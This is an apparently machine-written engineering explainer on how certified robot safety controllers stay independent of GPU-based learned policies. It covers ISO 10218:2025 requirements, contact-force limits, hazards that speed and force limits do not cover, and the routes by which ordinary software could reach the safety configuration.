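# Keeping safety-rated robot controllers independent of GPU-based learned policies

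## Learned policies, robot controllers and safety functions

A learned policy is a neural network that turns camera images, joint readings and often a language instruction into motion commands for a robot. It usually runs on a computer with a graphics processing unit (GPU). That computer has no safety rating, meaning that no test body has certified how rarely it fails or what the robot does when it fails. An industrial arm also contains a safety controller, which is certified hardware and software designed to stop the arm when it moves too fast, presses too hard or leaves its permitted space. Whether the safety controller protects people from every policy error depends on how the robot's electronics, sensors and brakes are connected.

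### From camera image to motor

When someone asks a collaborative arm, a light robot that works beside people without a fence, to put a bracket in a tray, the GPU receives a camera image, the text of the request and the current joint positions. The policy running on the GPU is probably a vision-language-action model (VLA), a learned policy built on a model pretrained on images and text. Most recent VLAs have between three and seven billion parameters, according to *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026), and they run at a few hertz, while the robot needs commands at tens of hertz.

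Black, Galliker and Levine (2025) report in *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* that the three-billion-parameter VLA π0 takes 46 milliseconds on an RTX 4090, a high-end consumer GPU, to process its inputs before it starts to generate any motion. The robot needs a new command every 20 milliseconds.

Developers get around this by having the network compute many commands at once. An action chunk is a short sequence of future motion commands that the policy outputs in one inference. In the usual notation, the policy is a distribution $\pi(A_t \mid o_t)$, where $o_t$ is the observation at time $t$ (images, instruction, joint state) and $A_t = [a_t, a_{t+1}, \dots, a_{t+H-1}]$ is a chunk of $H$ actions. Chunk length varies, and *Metamorphic Testing of Vision-Language Action-Enabled Robots* (2026) gives examples of 50 actions and of 4. The robot normally executes only the first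 part of a chunk, often about half, before the next one replaces it. If it executed half of a 50-action chunk at 50 actions per second, the arm would move for half a second based on one observation. In *Any2Act* (2026), the robot executes the first second of each two-second chunk.

The observation is also slightly old by the time the arm acts on it. If the policy takes a time $\delta$ to produce a chunk and the controller's timestep is $\Delta t$, the delay in timesteps is $d = \lfloor \delta / \Delta t \rfloor$. Black and colleagues cite a speed-optimised version of OpenVLA, a seven-billion-parameter model, for which its developers measured 321 milliseconds on an A100 data-centre GPU. At 50 commands a second, that makes $d = 16$. The robot pauses visibly if it waits for each chunk, but if it keeps moving while the GPU computes, the new chunk may not fit the old one. In their example, the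 old chunk takes the arm over an obstacle and the new one takes it underneath, so a naive switch between them produces a very high acceleration. Their remedy is to hold fixed the actions that the robot will execute anyway and generate the rest of the new chunk to match. This makes the motion smoother and faster, but it cannot count as protection because it is ordinary software on the unrated computer.

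Each action in the chunk then becomes a setpoint, a single position, velocity or torque command sent to the robot controller. On arms from Universal Robots, the Danish manufacturer of collaborative robots, an outside computer sends these commands through the robot's programming interface. According to Universal Robots' *Safety FAQ*, under the 2025 rules someone must explicitly grant that computer permission, the operator can always take back control with the handheld pendant, and a safety-rated function ensures that only one source commands the arm at a time. That function does not check whether the setpoints are sensible.

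The remaining steps are conventional. The motion controller interpolates between setpoints and calculates what each joint must do, and the drives supply current to the motors. Joint encoders measure the resulting positions and send them to the controller, and to the policy as part of its next observation.

### From safety input to brake

The second path bypasses the GPU computer and carries safety inputs to the safety controller. Some inputs come from people, through devices such as the red emergency button. Others come from the arm's own joint measurements and from protective devices around the arm, such as a light curtain (a row of beams that a person interrupts on entering) or a laser scanner near the floor. The safety controller compares all of these inputs with fixed limits and acts on the drive power and the brakes when one of them breaks a limit.

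The safety controller carries out safety functions, which are functions of the control system whose failure would immediately raise the risk of injury. A monitored speed limit is the standard example. Universal Robots lists limits on joint position and joint speed, on the speed and force of the tool and of the elbow, and on the arm's momentum and power, along with up to eight planes that bound its workspace. Most of these have two sets of values, normal and reduced, and an input signal selects between them, so that an arm can run fast behind a guard and slowly when someone comes close. The limits active at a given moment make up the safety envelope, the set of speeds, forces and positions that the safety controller permits. The envelope does not cover everything. For example, Universal Robots' *Safety Related Functions and Interfaces* warns that the company's safety system does not protect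 the end effector, meaning the gripper or other tool at the end of the arm, or monitor whether it works.

### How reliable a safety function must be

Safety controllers can also fail, so engineers rate each safety function by how rarely it fails. The Performance Level (PL) of ISO 13849 runs from a to e, and the Safety Integrity Level (SIL) of IEC 61508 and IEC 62061 runs upward from 1. Both scales are based on PFH, the average frequency of dangerous failure of a safety function per hour. A dangerous failure leaves the function unable to act when someone needs it. It leads to injury only if a person is in harm's way before anyone notices the fault.

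PL d and SIL 2, the levels that matter most for robot arms, cover the same range, from $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-6}$ dangerous failures per hour. In a fleet of a thousand arms running day and night, the upper end of that range would mean almost nine dangerous failures a year of any one safety function. Universal Robots' *Safety Functions Table* lists a PFH below $1.8 \times 10^{-7}$ for every function, which would mean fewer than two a year in the same fleet. But an integrator, the company that builds the arm into a working installation, has to add up the values along the whole chain. If a laser scanner triggers the stop, its PFH is added to the arm's.

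PFH describes random hardware faults, such as a transistor breaking down or a relay contact welding shut, where nobody can predict which unit will fail next. Systematic faults, such as a programming error, a wrong specification or an incorrectly entered limit, are present in every copy from the first day and produce the same failure whenever the same conditions return, so no failure rate captures them. Engineers guard against systematic faults with disciplined specification, review and testing, and the standards prescribe how thorough that work must be at each level.

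The classic defence against random faults is a second channel. In the architecture that ISO 13849 calls Category 3, two channels carry out the safety function and monitor each other, so that a single fault cannot disable it. IEC 62061 calls a similar idea hardware fault tolerance (HFT), where HFT 1 means that the function survives one fault. The channels do not need dedicated chips. Texas Instruments' *Designing functional safety architectures for industrial robots* (2022) describes one layout with two separate safety processors and another in which the first channel shares the robot's central computing processor and the second shares its communication processor. A second channel is much less effective against systematic faults than random ones, because two chips running the same program will repeat the same programming error.

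### The minimum in ISO 10218-1:2025

The governing standard for industrial arms is ISO 10218-1, *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 1*, whose third edition appeared in February 2025. It covers the arm, controller and interfaces as the manufacturer delivers them. Part 2 covers the finished application, including the tool, the workpiece and the task program. A learned policy on an outside computer most resembles a task program, so on a plain reading the integrator is responsible for it, rather than the arm's manufacturer.

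The 2011 edition gave manufacturers two ways to build a safety function: PL d with Category 3, or SIL 2 with HFT 1 and a mission time of at least 20 years. Both remain, and *New standards for industrial robots* (Ferraro, Freda and Pera, 2025) reports a third from the final draft: PL d or SIL 2 with a PFH below $4.43 \times 10^{-7}$ per hour and no fixed architecture. A single channel with self-testing, which ISO 13849 calls Category 2, can now be enough.

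ELE Times' *The Revised Industrial Robot Safety Standard* reprints an account by an Analog Devices engineer who sat on the committee, describing the years of debate over mandatory redundancy that lie behind the PFH value. The value is in the better half of the PL d range and corresponds to what two-channel designs traditionally achieve. To reach it with one channel, a designer needs a mean time to dangerous failure of 62 years and self-tests that catch 90 per cent of dangerous failures. The engineer supported dropping mandatory redundancy partly because modern semiconductors fail less and test themselves more often than older mechanical parts, and partly because systematic faults are the greater worry in complex technology. The second point is sound, but a low PFH is no evidence that systematic faults are absent. In KEBA's *The new robotics standard ISO 10218* (2024), an interview from a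 year before the standard's publication, the automation company's safety product manager was already asking whether single-channel safety would spread through robotics.

PL b or SIL 1 is enough for a Class I robot, which is an arm with a moving mass of at most 10 kilograms, a maximum tool speed of 250 millimetres per second and a maximum force of 50 newtons. The arm must stay within these limits by its construction, without relying on any safety function. In *The new standards for industrial robots*, IBF Solutions expects the vast majority of industrial robots to fall in Class II, where the full requirements apply.

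The new edition also specifies many more safety functions. Universal Robots counts 15, up from four in the old edition. *Warning! Explicit Content* (Nelson Shea, 2025) gives the number as more than 20. Nelson Shea led the committee and works for Universal Robots' parent group. The older two-channel design is still the norm. Universal Robots holds certificates to the 2011 edition, expects its new certificates in January 2027 and intends to keep Category 3. The European Union listed the new standards as harmonised only on 7 September 2026, so machines built to them are now presumed to meet the legal requirements the standards cover.

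### Ways of stopping

Almost everything a safety controller does ends in a stop, and IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines, distinguishes three kinds:

| Stop category | What happens | Typical use on a Universal Robots arm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Drive power goes off at once; the arm comes to rest without controlled braking by the motors | A fault, or motion beyond a safety limit |
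| 1 | The motors brake the arm, then drive power goes off | Emergency stop |
| 2 | The motors brake the arm and hold it there with power on | Stop on a signal from a scanner or light curtain |

After a category 2 stop, the motors still have power and could start again at any moment, so the safety controller has to keep checking that the robot is stationary. Category 0 and 1 stops prevent a restart by removing power, which is why Universal Robots defines the safe state of its arms as a stop with drive power removed.

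A person triggers an emergency stop by pressing a button, while a safety function triggers a protective stop automatically, even if no one has noticed the danger. The protective stop has the higher default reliability requirement in Part 2. IBF Solutions gives the defaults as PL d or SIL 2 for the protective stop and PL c or SIL 1 for the emergency stop. This ordering makes sense if the protective stop is the routine safeguard and the emergency stop is a backup for hazards it misses.

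Two techniques use these functions to let people and robot arms share a space. Speed and separation monitoring slows or stops the robot so that it is at rest before a person can reach it. Power and force limiting allows contact but keeps the force and pressure below limits related to pain and injury. ISO has dropped the term "collaborative robot" because it considers that only an application can be collaborative. This matters in practice because an arm that is harmless with a soft gripper is dangerous when it holds a knife.

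### Why the policy stays outside

None of the safety functions above contains a learned policy, because engineers verify a safety function against a specification. Given the specification "Stop when the tool exceeds 250 millimetres per second", for example, a tester can check the finished controller by testing each limit and fault. The bracket task has no such specification. The developers have demonstrations, a training procedure and a sentence in English, but none of these states the correct motion for every image the camera might deliver. A tester therefore cannot verify the network and can only sample situations and count successes.

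Such counts are weak evidence. Kadam and Parsa review findings that some VLAs with near-perfect benchmark scores fail after small changes to the scene. Many policies also begin each inference from random noise, so the same image can lead to different action chunks on different runs. A PFH figure for the GPU would not help, because it covers random hardware failures. When a policy drives the gripper into someone's forearm, the hardware may be working correctly. The fault is systematic and lies in billions of weights that no reviewer can check one by one. Retraining the policy would also void any confidence gained from earlier tests.

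Engineers therefore leave the policy unverified and verify the safety controller instead. This choice is the basis for the claim at issue, that people are protected whatever the policy commands. The policy can move the arm only through the drives. The safety controller measures the arm's movement and can cut power to the drives without relying on the GPU computer. An unsafe setpoint therefore results in a stop at the edge of the safety envelope, whether the cause is poor training, a crashed program or an intruder. Universal Robots similarly writes that the "fundamental collaborative safety" of its robots "cannot be disabled", although it adds that users may configure, deactivate or mute certain safety functions as far as the standards permit.

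If the claim is true, it holds for every network, including ones not yet trained, so a factory could change its policy every week without revising its safety case. The claim holds only if the safety controller keeps working when the GPU computer fails, the safety controller's sensors detect the scene accurately, the arm stops before it reaches anyone, motion inside the envelope does no harm, and a stationary arm is safe.

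## What limits on speed, force and workspace do and do not prevent

Engineers set the safety envelope's limits mainly to keep the arm from striking or squeezing someone. These limits protect people much less from whatever the arm is holding, and a learned policy may direct the arm to pick up almost anything within reach.

### What the safety controller measures

Every speed and position limit relies on the joint encoders. For a joint limit, the controller compares an encoder reading, or its rate of change, directly with a number. A tool limit also requires a geometric model of the arm. The tool's velocity is $v = J(q)\,\dot q$, where $q$ stands for the joint angles, $\dot q$ for their speeds, and the matrix $J$ depends on the arm's posture and on the tool centre point (TCP), the point the integrator declared to be the working tip.

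No sensor tracks the tip of the tool, so if someone replaces a 10-centimetre gripper with a 30-centimetre one and forgets to update the tool centre point (TCP) setting, the controller keeps monitoring a point 20 centimetres short of the real tip. Part 2 of ISO 10218 has separate clauses on setting the TCP and setting the payload, according to the contents list in the British edition, BSI's *Robotics* (2025).

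| Limit | How the controller obtains the value | What remains possible inside it |
|---|---|---|
| Joint position (angle) | Encoder reading | Any posture in the permitted range, including one that traps a hand between two links |
| Joint speed (angle per second) | Rate of change of the encoder reading | A fast tool, when the arm is stretched out or several joints turn together |
| Tool speed (millimetres per second at the TCP) | Calculation from all joints and the TCP setting | Fast rotation around the TCP; slow crushing |
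| Workspace planes (position of tool and elbow) | Calculation from the joint angles | Any motion on the permitted side, even if a person is standing there |
| Force (newtons at the tool) | Estimate from motor current or joint torque | A steady push below the limit; a light touch with something sharp |

Exceeding any of these limits triggers a protective stop. The arm still travels some distance before it stops, so it overshoots a workspace plane and can reach the hazard unless the integrator has placed the plane far enough in front of it. With a force limit, the arm is already touching someone when the stop begins.

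Reduced speed is a special case of the tool-speed limit. Part 2 makes it mandatory and caps it at 250 millimetres per second, with a default reliability of PL d or SIL 2, according to IBF Solutions. The same cap is commonly used in manual programming, where a technician stands next to the arm and needs time to step back or release the enabling switch. The cap does not limit force or pressure, so an arm moving at a tenth of that speed can still crush a hand against a table if nothing else limits its force.

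Force is the hardest quantity to monitor because most arms have no sensor at the point of contact. The controller calculates the torque each joint should need to carry the arm and its declared payload through the current motion, then subtracts this from the torque it measures or infers from motor current. It attributes the remainder to contact and estimates the contact force $F$ from the relation $\tau = J(q)^{T} F$, where $\tau$ is the vector of joint torques that the force produces. An undeclared two-kilogram workpiece therefore registers as a steady push of about 20 newtons. When the arm is stretched out straight, a force along its length passes almost through the joint axes and produces hardly any torque. Small motor torques can then press very hard along that line, as in a toggle clamp, while the estimated force stays low.

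The estimate also comes late. Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues (2024), in *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments*, cite experiments in which stopping on a motor-current signal was too slow to reduce the first force peak much. Stopping this way mainly reduces the squeezing force that follows. The first peak depends on the arm's speed and mass before contact, which is why power and force limiting relies heavily on a speed limit.

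### From a pain threshold to a permitted speed

The contact limits for the body come from pain measurements. Researchers at the University of Mainz pressed on 29 body regions of 100 healthy adults and recorded the force and pressure at which pain began, according to *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026). An institute of the German accident insurers had compiled earlier recommendations, and DGUV's *Medical/biomechanical requirements* describes how they were incorporated into ISO/TS 15066, the 2016 technical specification for collaborative robots. Zanella and colleagues report that Annex M of ISO 10218-2:2025 adopts the specification's contact limits and methods unchanged.

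The limits depend on whether the person can move away. A contact is quasi-static, or clamping, when the arm traps a body part against something else, and transient when the arm pushes a body part that is free to recoil. The specification applies its transient limits to contacts shorter than half a second, and allows at least twice the clamping force because tissue tolerates brief loads better. Each body region also has a pressure limit, which matters for edges and tips. With broad or padded surfaces, the force limit is usually reached first.

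To turn a force into a speed, the specification reduces the collision to two masses with a spring between them. The robot has an effective mass $m_R$, the part of its inertia that takes part in a blow at that point and in that direction. The body region has an effective mass $m_H$, and the tissue is a spring of stiffness $k$. The robot arrives at speed $v$ while the person stands still. At maximum compression both masses move at the same speed, and conservation of momentum fixes how much kinetic energy has gone into the tissue by then:

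$$E = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mu v^2, \qquad \mu = \frac{m_R\, m_H}{m_R + m_H}$$

Here $\mu$ is the effective mass of the two bodies together. A spring compressed to a force $F$ holds energy $F^2/2k$. Setting the two energies equal gives the highest speed that keeps the force below $F_{\max}$:

$$v_{\max} = \frac{F_{\max}}{\sqrt{\mu k}}$$

For the chest, ISO/TS 15066 lists an effective mass of 40 kilograms, a stiffness of 25 newtons per millimetre and a clamping limit of 140 newtons. A brief impact may reach twice that limit, or 280 newtons. If an arm has 20 kilograms of moving parts and carries no load, the specification's simple rule counts half of that mass, so the robot's effective mass $m_R$ is 10 kilograms and the reduced mass $\mu$ is 8 kilograms. The tissue may absorb $280^2 / (2 \times 25{,}000)$, or about 1.6 joules, so the permitted speed is 0.63 metres per second. A five-kilogram load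 counts in full and lowers the permitted speed to 0.54 metres per second.

If there is a wall behind the person, the chest cannot recoil, so $\mu$ rises to the robot's full 10 kilograms. If the integrator also keeps the first peak below the clamping limit of 140 newtons, which is the cautious choice, the permitted speed falls to 0.28 metres per second. Stiffer regions absorb less energy before they reach a given force. InMotion's *Cobot Safety*, a vendor's guide, lists 75 newtons per millimetre for the hand and fingers, three times the chest value, and describes them as the most common point of contact.

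The same formula shows that limiting speed to 250 millimetres per second does not guarantee safe contact. A large industrial arm with 400 kilograms of moving parts has an effective mass of 200 kilograms under the half-mass rule. If it hits a chest with a wall behind it at that speed, the model gives a peak force of about 560 newtons, twice the transient limit. Thumm and colleagues raise this objection to the final draft of Part 2, which they read as treating any contact below that speed as safe. They add that the provision makes sense only for blunt shapes.

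Kirschner and colleagues found the half-mass rule incorrect. The alternative is to use the reflected mass, which engineers calculate from the arm's posture and the direction of impact. This calculation is manageable for a fixed program because the integrator knows the arm's posture at each place where it might hit someone. A learned policy may reach the same tray with the elbow high on one run and low on the next, so the integrator has to use the worst-case posture the joint limits allow.

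The calculation also assumes that the person stands still, but the controller limits only the arm's speed. If someone walks into the arm at 1.6 metres per second, a common assumption in safety calculations, the closing speed in the chest example rises from 0.63 to 2.2 metres per second and the energy grows more than twelvefold.

Even with these weaknesses, a speed limit derived from contact energy prevents the most violent impacts. A lawsuit against Figure AI, an American maker of humanoid robots, involves a robot that allegedly lacked adequate protection of this kind. Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025) reports that Robert Gruendel, the company's former head of product safety, filed the complaint on 21 November 2025 in a federal court in California. He claims the company dismissed him days after he raised safety concerns.

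According to the complaint, as described in Landymore's *Whistleblower Says He Was Fired for Warning Execs*, Gruendel measured blows from the Figure 02 robot in impact tests that were "twenty times higher than the threshold of pain". He estimated the force at more than twice what it takes to fracture an adult skull. The complaint also describes a malfunction in which a robot narrowly missed an employee and left a quarter-inch-deep gash in a steel refrigerator door. A law firm's summary, DDG's *Safety of Humanoid Robots and Whistleblower Protections* (2025), adds that he had recommended keeping a certified emergency stop.

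Figure AI says it dismissed Gruendel for poor performance and calls his allegations "falsehoods that Figure will thoroughly discredit in court". If the factor of twenty refers to force, the blows would have roughly ten times the force that the specification allows in a brief impact. The published accounts do not give the body region or the test method, so nobody outside the case can check that comparison.

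### Harm without breaking a limit

Even when every limit is correctly set and working, a policy can cause harm with a sharp edge or with energy from another source, because the limits cap only the energy that the arm delivers through blunt contact.

A blade or pointed tool concentrates force on a small area. ISO/TS 15066 limits clamping pressure on the breastbone to 120 newtons per square centimetre and allows twice that for a brief impact. If the arm in the chest example holds a screwdriver with a tip of a tenth of a square centimetre, the permitted force drops from 280 to 24 newtons and the permitted speed from 63 to about 5 centimetres per second. The safety controller receives no signal that the gripper is holding a screwdriver, so it still allows 63 centimetres per second. Even 5 centimetres per second may be too fast for a knife, since Thumm and colleagues cite a laboratory study of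 clamped contacts with sharp or edged shapes that found the ISO limits too high to prevent skin damage.

A policy can drop a load by opening the gripper, which many VLAs control with a single number in each action. A five-kilogram casting that falls one metre hits the floor or someone's foot with 49 joules, about thirty times the energy that the specification allows against a chest. Speed and force limits do not prevent this, because no joint moves too fast and the arm applies no force to anyone. Cutting drive power would not help once the casting has left the gripper, and Universal Robots' safety system does not monitor the gripper, as described in the previous section.

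An arm can scald someone with even less motion by slowly tipping a kettle over their hand while staying well inside its workspace. Some controllers offer a safety-rated limit on the tool's tilt, which would prevent the spill but also keep the arm from pouring into a cup.

A long workpiece can move fast even when the tool stays within its speed limit. Suppose the policy has the robot pick up a bar that reaches one metre from the wrist, then turn the wrist at half a revolution per second. The TCP lies on the axis of rotation, so it barely moves, but the far end of the bar travels at 3.1 metres per second, more than twelve times the reduced-speed cap. The end may also sweep across a workspace plane that the tool never crosses. A low limit on wrist speed would contain this motion, but the integrator would need to have chosen it with the bar in mind.

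*Runtime Safety Filtering for Two-Terminal Hazards in Robotic Battery Recycling* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026) studies an electrical hazard in simulation. A used battery cell may still hold charge, and a metal object that bridges its two terminals will short-circuit it. The hazard exists only when the object the robot is carrying is close to both terminals at once. Because the energy comes from the cell, limiting the arm's force and speed does not reduce the hazard.

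In simulation, the researchers gave OpenVLA, the seven-billion-parameter model mentioned earlier, ordinary pick-and-place tasks with harmless instructions and left its weights unchanged. They replaced one object in the scene with a battery module whose terminals were two exposed metal bars, and treated the groceries the arm was carrying as conductors. With the module at bench height, the arm carried its load over the top, and the load never came closer than 35 millimetres to both bars at once. When the researchers raised the bars to the height at which the policy carries objects, a can touched both in 4 of 192 runs.

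In a second set of tasks, the carried bowl never came within 250 millimetres of both terminals while the module stood beside the bowl's route. After the researchers moved the module onto the route, the bowl came within 20 millimetres of both in 9.4 per cent of runs. The hazard depended on where the module stood and the path the policy usually took. Contact monitoring missed most of the close approaches because they involved no contact.

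A workspace limit can reject many more movements than necessary. A zone that keeps the load 40 millimetres from each terminal would have rejected 41.9 per cent of the policy's steps, while a rule against being that close to both at once would have rejected 3.7 per cent. The exact rule also depends on the size and orientation of the load, which fixed planes cannot represent. However, when Cao and colleagues tuned the distance separately for each rule and had a software filter move the load away, both rules gave nearly the same balance between safety and task success. A simple zone may therefore be good enough, but whoever sets it still has to know where the terminals are and how large the load is. Correlated errors in the estimated size of the load did more damage than larger independent errors in the terminal positions.

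The study shows that an untampered policy can create such a hazard during ordinary work. It cannot show how often this would happen in a recycling plant, because the researchers scored only geometry and caused the contacts by placing the terminals in the policy's path.

### Whether the risk assessment can cover the rest

Safety engineers would answer that the integrator, not the safety controller, is responsible for hazards such as knives and kettles. Before an arm enters service, the integrator carries out a risk assessment of the whole application and deals with these hazards at their source by guarding the blade, choosing a gripper that holds on when power fails, and keeping people's feet out from under the load.

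The standards support this division of labour. BSI's contents list for Part 2 includes clauses on the shape and surfaces of end effectors, tool-exchange systems, hazardous substances, and temperature and fire. Part 2's European annex links the legal requirement on falling or ejected objects to the clause on end effectors. The new Part 1 covers hazards that the integrator can reasonably foresee in intended use and misuse (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026, *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*).

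The reply succeeds for the bracket task, which involves one gripper, one kind of bracket and one tray. The integrator can round off the gripper's fingers, check the brackets for sharp edges, enter the correct payload and measure the contact forces where the arm might hit someone. A badly trained policy could still make the arm wave a bracket about, but the integrator would already have assessed the bracket.

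The reply is much weaker for a policy that chooses its own tools and tasks. For example, an arm with five tools, forty kinds of object and ten places to work on the bench has 2,000 possible combinations, not counting the order of steps or the people nearby. The battery study suggests that the combinations matter more than the individual items, since the can was harmless, the module was harmless beside the route, and the instruction was routine. Such a policy also has no programmed path to check for the worst contact. Thumm and colleagues point out that several earlier safety methods rule out clamping by assuming a trajectory fixed in advance, which an autonomous robot does not have.

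When a robot accepts instructions in plain language, someone will foreseeably ask for a task the integrator never considered. The integrator cannot list these tasks in advance, so an assessment of foreseeable tasks will still be incomplete.

A tool changer can report which tool is attached, and the safety controller can switch to slower limits for sharp tools, provided that the report is as reliable as a safety function. This does not help with objects that the arm picks up with an ordinary gripper. If a camera and a neural network identify those objects, the protection depends on software that nobody has verified. The integrator could instead assume that every object is sharp and every contact is a clamping one, but the screwdriver example suggests a speed of 5 centimetres per second or less, which few factories would accept. A solid fence protects people from most of these hazards whatever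 the task, but they can then no longer share the space with the robot.

The remaining option is to control what is within the arm's reach. Even a poor policy cannot use knives, hot liquids or charged cells that are not on the bench. This protection is sound and requires no knowledge of the network, but the safety controller does not provide it. It also means that a factory could change its policy every week without revising its safety case only as long as the objects and tasks remain those in the risk assessment. If a supervisor leaves a knife on the bench and asks the robot to open some boxes, the application has changed, even though the arm, the limits and the network are the same.

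## What independence requires

The limits on speed, force and workspace protect people only while the integrator's settings stay in place. Many robot arms let outside computers change those limits, or the information the limits depend on, usually for good practical reasons.

### The argument and its premises

The claim that people stay protected whatever the policy commands rests on four premises:

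1. A safety function covers every hazardous motion.
2. Each safety function works at its rated integrity for any stream of setpoints.
3. The policy computer cannot change the safety function, its parameters or its inputs.
4. The state that the safety function enforces, normally a stop, is safe.

If all four premises are true, a setpoint can hurt someone only when the safety function fails, which is rare for a function with its rating. But if any of them is false, some sequence of commands can cause harm, and nobody can show that a learned policy will never produce that sequence.

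The evidence that safety functions cover every hazardous motion comes from the risk assessment and the list of functions in ISO 10218. Nelson Shea writes that every robot manufacturer now has gaps to fill, and she expects the 2011 edition to remain valid until about spring 2027. One of her examples is an external axis, such as a rail that carries the whole arm. If the tool moves at 250 millimetres per second relative to the base while the rail moves at 500 in the same direction, the tool approaches a bystander at 750, but a speed limit measured from the base would not trip. The new edition requires manufacturers to explain how the robot's speed limit can apply to the combined motion. The knife and kettle examples show that some hazards have no matching safety function, so the premise that every hazardous motion is covered holds at best for the tasks and objects in the risk assessment.

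The evidence for rated integrity is stronger. A manufacturer cannot know which programs its customers will run, so the certificate has to hold for all of them. One weak point is the demand rate, meaning how often a safety function has to act. Some arms cut drive power with contactors, which are heavy relays that wear out. Engineers rate a contactor by $B_{10D}$, the number of operations after which 10 per cent of samples have failed dangerously. ISO 13849 converts this into a mean time to dangerous failure:

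$$MTTF_D = \frac{B_{10D}}{0.1\, n_{op}}$$

Here $n_{op}$ is the number of operations per year. Suppose $B_{10D}$ is 1.3 million. If the policy causes one power cut an hour, day and night, the contactor's mean time to dangerous failure is about 1,480 years. At one cut a minute, it drops to 25 years, below the 62 years that a single-channel design needs to reach the new PFH value. A policy that keeps running into its limits can therefore wear out the hardware that enforces them. Someone usually has to clear each stop, which keeps the rate low, but automatic restart removes that check. The integrator can restore it by counting stops and locking the robot after a set number.

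The evidence that stopping a robot is safe comes from long experience with arms bolted to the floor. Even so, stopping can be unsafe in some cases, such as when a hand is already trapped under the tool.

Whether the policy computer can change the safety function depends on how the integrator wired and configured the particular installation, so no certificate can rule it out.

### Four meanings of separation

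Engineers use "independent" for at least four different properties, and an installation can have some of them without the others.

Physical separation means that the policy and the safety functions run on different hardware, ideally with different power supplies. An inspector can check this by opening the cabinet. Separation reduces the chance that one event, such as a power surge, disables both. However, two computers in separate cabinets can still exchange settings over a network cable.

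Freedom from interference means that a fault in one element cannot make a safety-related element fail. Separate hardware helps, but shared hardware can also meet this requirement. In one of the Texas Instruments layouts described earlier, the safety channels share processors with ordinary robot software. If the policy computer sent setpoints at ten times the expected rate, handling them could take up the processor time needed to check the speed limit. The designer can prevent this by reserving processor time and memory for the safety task, and can add a timer that stops the robot if the task runs late.

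Diversity of design means that two channels doing the same job use different chips, code or measuring principles, so that one mistake is unlikely to affect both. It is useful between the two channels inside the safety controller. The differences between a GPU running a neural network and a microcontroller comparing speeds do not give this protection, because the two do different jobs. If the integrator enters the wrong speed limit, for example, the policy will not detect the error.

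Independence of judgement means that the safety controller uses its own evidence to decide whether a motion is dangerous. A controller with its own cabinet, protected processor time and two different chips still lacks this independence if it relies on the policy's vision software to detect people nearby. If the software misses someone, both chips may process its output correctly and still allow the robot to move at full speed beside that person.

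The safety controller must be free from interference by the learned policy and must make its decisions independently of it. Physical separation makes freedom from interference easier to prove, and diversity makes the safety controller itself more trustworthy, but neither replaces these two requirements.

A simple model makes the requirement precise. Let the safety controller's decision to permit motion or stop be

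$$s = D(y, \theta, z, r)$$

where $y$ stands for the measured inputs, $\theta$ for the parameters (limits, payload, tool centre point), $z$ for the selected zone or mode, and $r$ for the reset signal. The safety function is independent of the policy if nothing the GPU computer sends can alter the program $D$, or alter $\theta$, $z$ or $r$ so that the controller permits more. The policy may affect $y$ only by moving the arm, because that is the motion the controller has to measure.

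### Routes from ordinary software to the safety side

Each of the following routes exists because it makes the robot more useful or easier to maintain.

| Route | Why it exists | What can go wrong | Usual barrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payload and tool-centre settings | Loads and tools change during work | The controller misjudges force, or monitors the speed of the wrong point | Checksummed parameters behind a password |
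| Selection of safety zones or modes | The arm can work faster when nobody is near | Fast limits apply while someone is close | Safety-rated inputs from a rated sensor or switch |
| Automatic restart after a stop | Nobody has to walk to the robot | The arm moves while someone is still within reach | Manual reset by a person who can see the area |
| Shared network | One cable carries setpoints and safety signals | A stop message arrives late, altered or not at all | A safety protocol |
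| Remote access | Suppliers can update and repair software | Someone changes the limits from elsewhere | Separate networks and confirmation at the robot |

The contents list of ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements*, Part 1, includes clauses on parameterizing safety functions, on communications, and on restart and reset, as well as an annex on implementing restart and reset.

A checksum is a short number that the controller calculates from all the safety parameters. If one parameter changes, the checksum almost certainly changes too. The integrator records it after testing the installation, and an inspector can later compare that record with the number on the screen. This comparison can reveal a change, but not whether the original limits were right. Anyone with permission to save a new configuration also gets a new, valid checksum, so the protection depends on who has the password. That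 protection is lost if a technician stores the password in a setup script on the GPU computer.

A safety-rated input usually has two wires carrying the same signal, and the controller stops the robot if they disagree. The rating does not cover anything upstream of the controller's terminals. If the GPU computer drives both wires, the controller receives two matching signals from one unverified program.

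A manual reset takes two steps under ISO 13849. Someone deliberately operates a reset device from a place with a view of the danger area, which allows the robot to accept a start command. A separate command then starts it. The reset button should be outside the robot's reach and in a place where nothing, such as a pillar, blocks the view.

Safety protocols allow devices to exchange safety data over a network that isn't trustworthy. The Analog Devices engineer in ELE Times notes that the 2011 edition of ISO 10218 did not cover sending safety data over a network. The new edition focuses on the "black channel" approach, in which only the sending and receiving devices need a safety rating. It sets separate requirements for the network inside the robot and the link to outside equipment. The engineer thinks a "white channel", in which developers design the whole communication path to safety standards,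 may suit the internal network better, where timing is stricter.

In a typical black-channel protocol, the sender adds a running number, a connection identifier and a checksum to every safety message. The receiver uses the running number to detect lost, repeated or reordered messages, the identifier to detect messages from the wrong device, and the checksum to detect altered data. It also detects delay or silence by checking that a fresh message arrives within a fixed time. When a check fails, the receiver puts the robot into its safe state.

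With a 32-bit checksum, a randomly altered message passes with a probability of about $2^{-32}$, or $2.3 \times 10^{-10}$. If interference alters one message an hour, the receiver will accept about $2.3 \times 10^{-10}$ bad messages per hour. Designers commonly allot 1 per cent of a safety function's permitted failure rate to communication errors. At the upper end of SIL 2, that is $10^{-8}$ per hour, well above the rate with the checksum. But if the network altered all of 100 messages a second and the receiver only discarded the bad ones it caught, it would accept about $8 \times 10^{-5}$ bad messages per hour, far more than the limit. Repeated errors must therefore stop the robot.

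With such a protocol, the GPU computer can share a cable with the safety system. If it overloads the network with camera images, the safety messages arrive late and the robot stops, which interrupts production but does not endanger anyone.

The protocol does not provide security, however. An ordinary checksum uses no secret key, so an intruder who knows the protocol can forge a valid message. The new ISO 10218 therefore requires a cybersecurity risk assessment and refers to IEC TS 63074, which relies on the IEC 62443 series on industrial security. A GPU computer that downloads new weights for a learned policy needs an outside connection, and an intruder who takes over the computer is already on the robot's network. A firewall that lets only setpoints through to the robot blocks most of this access.

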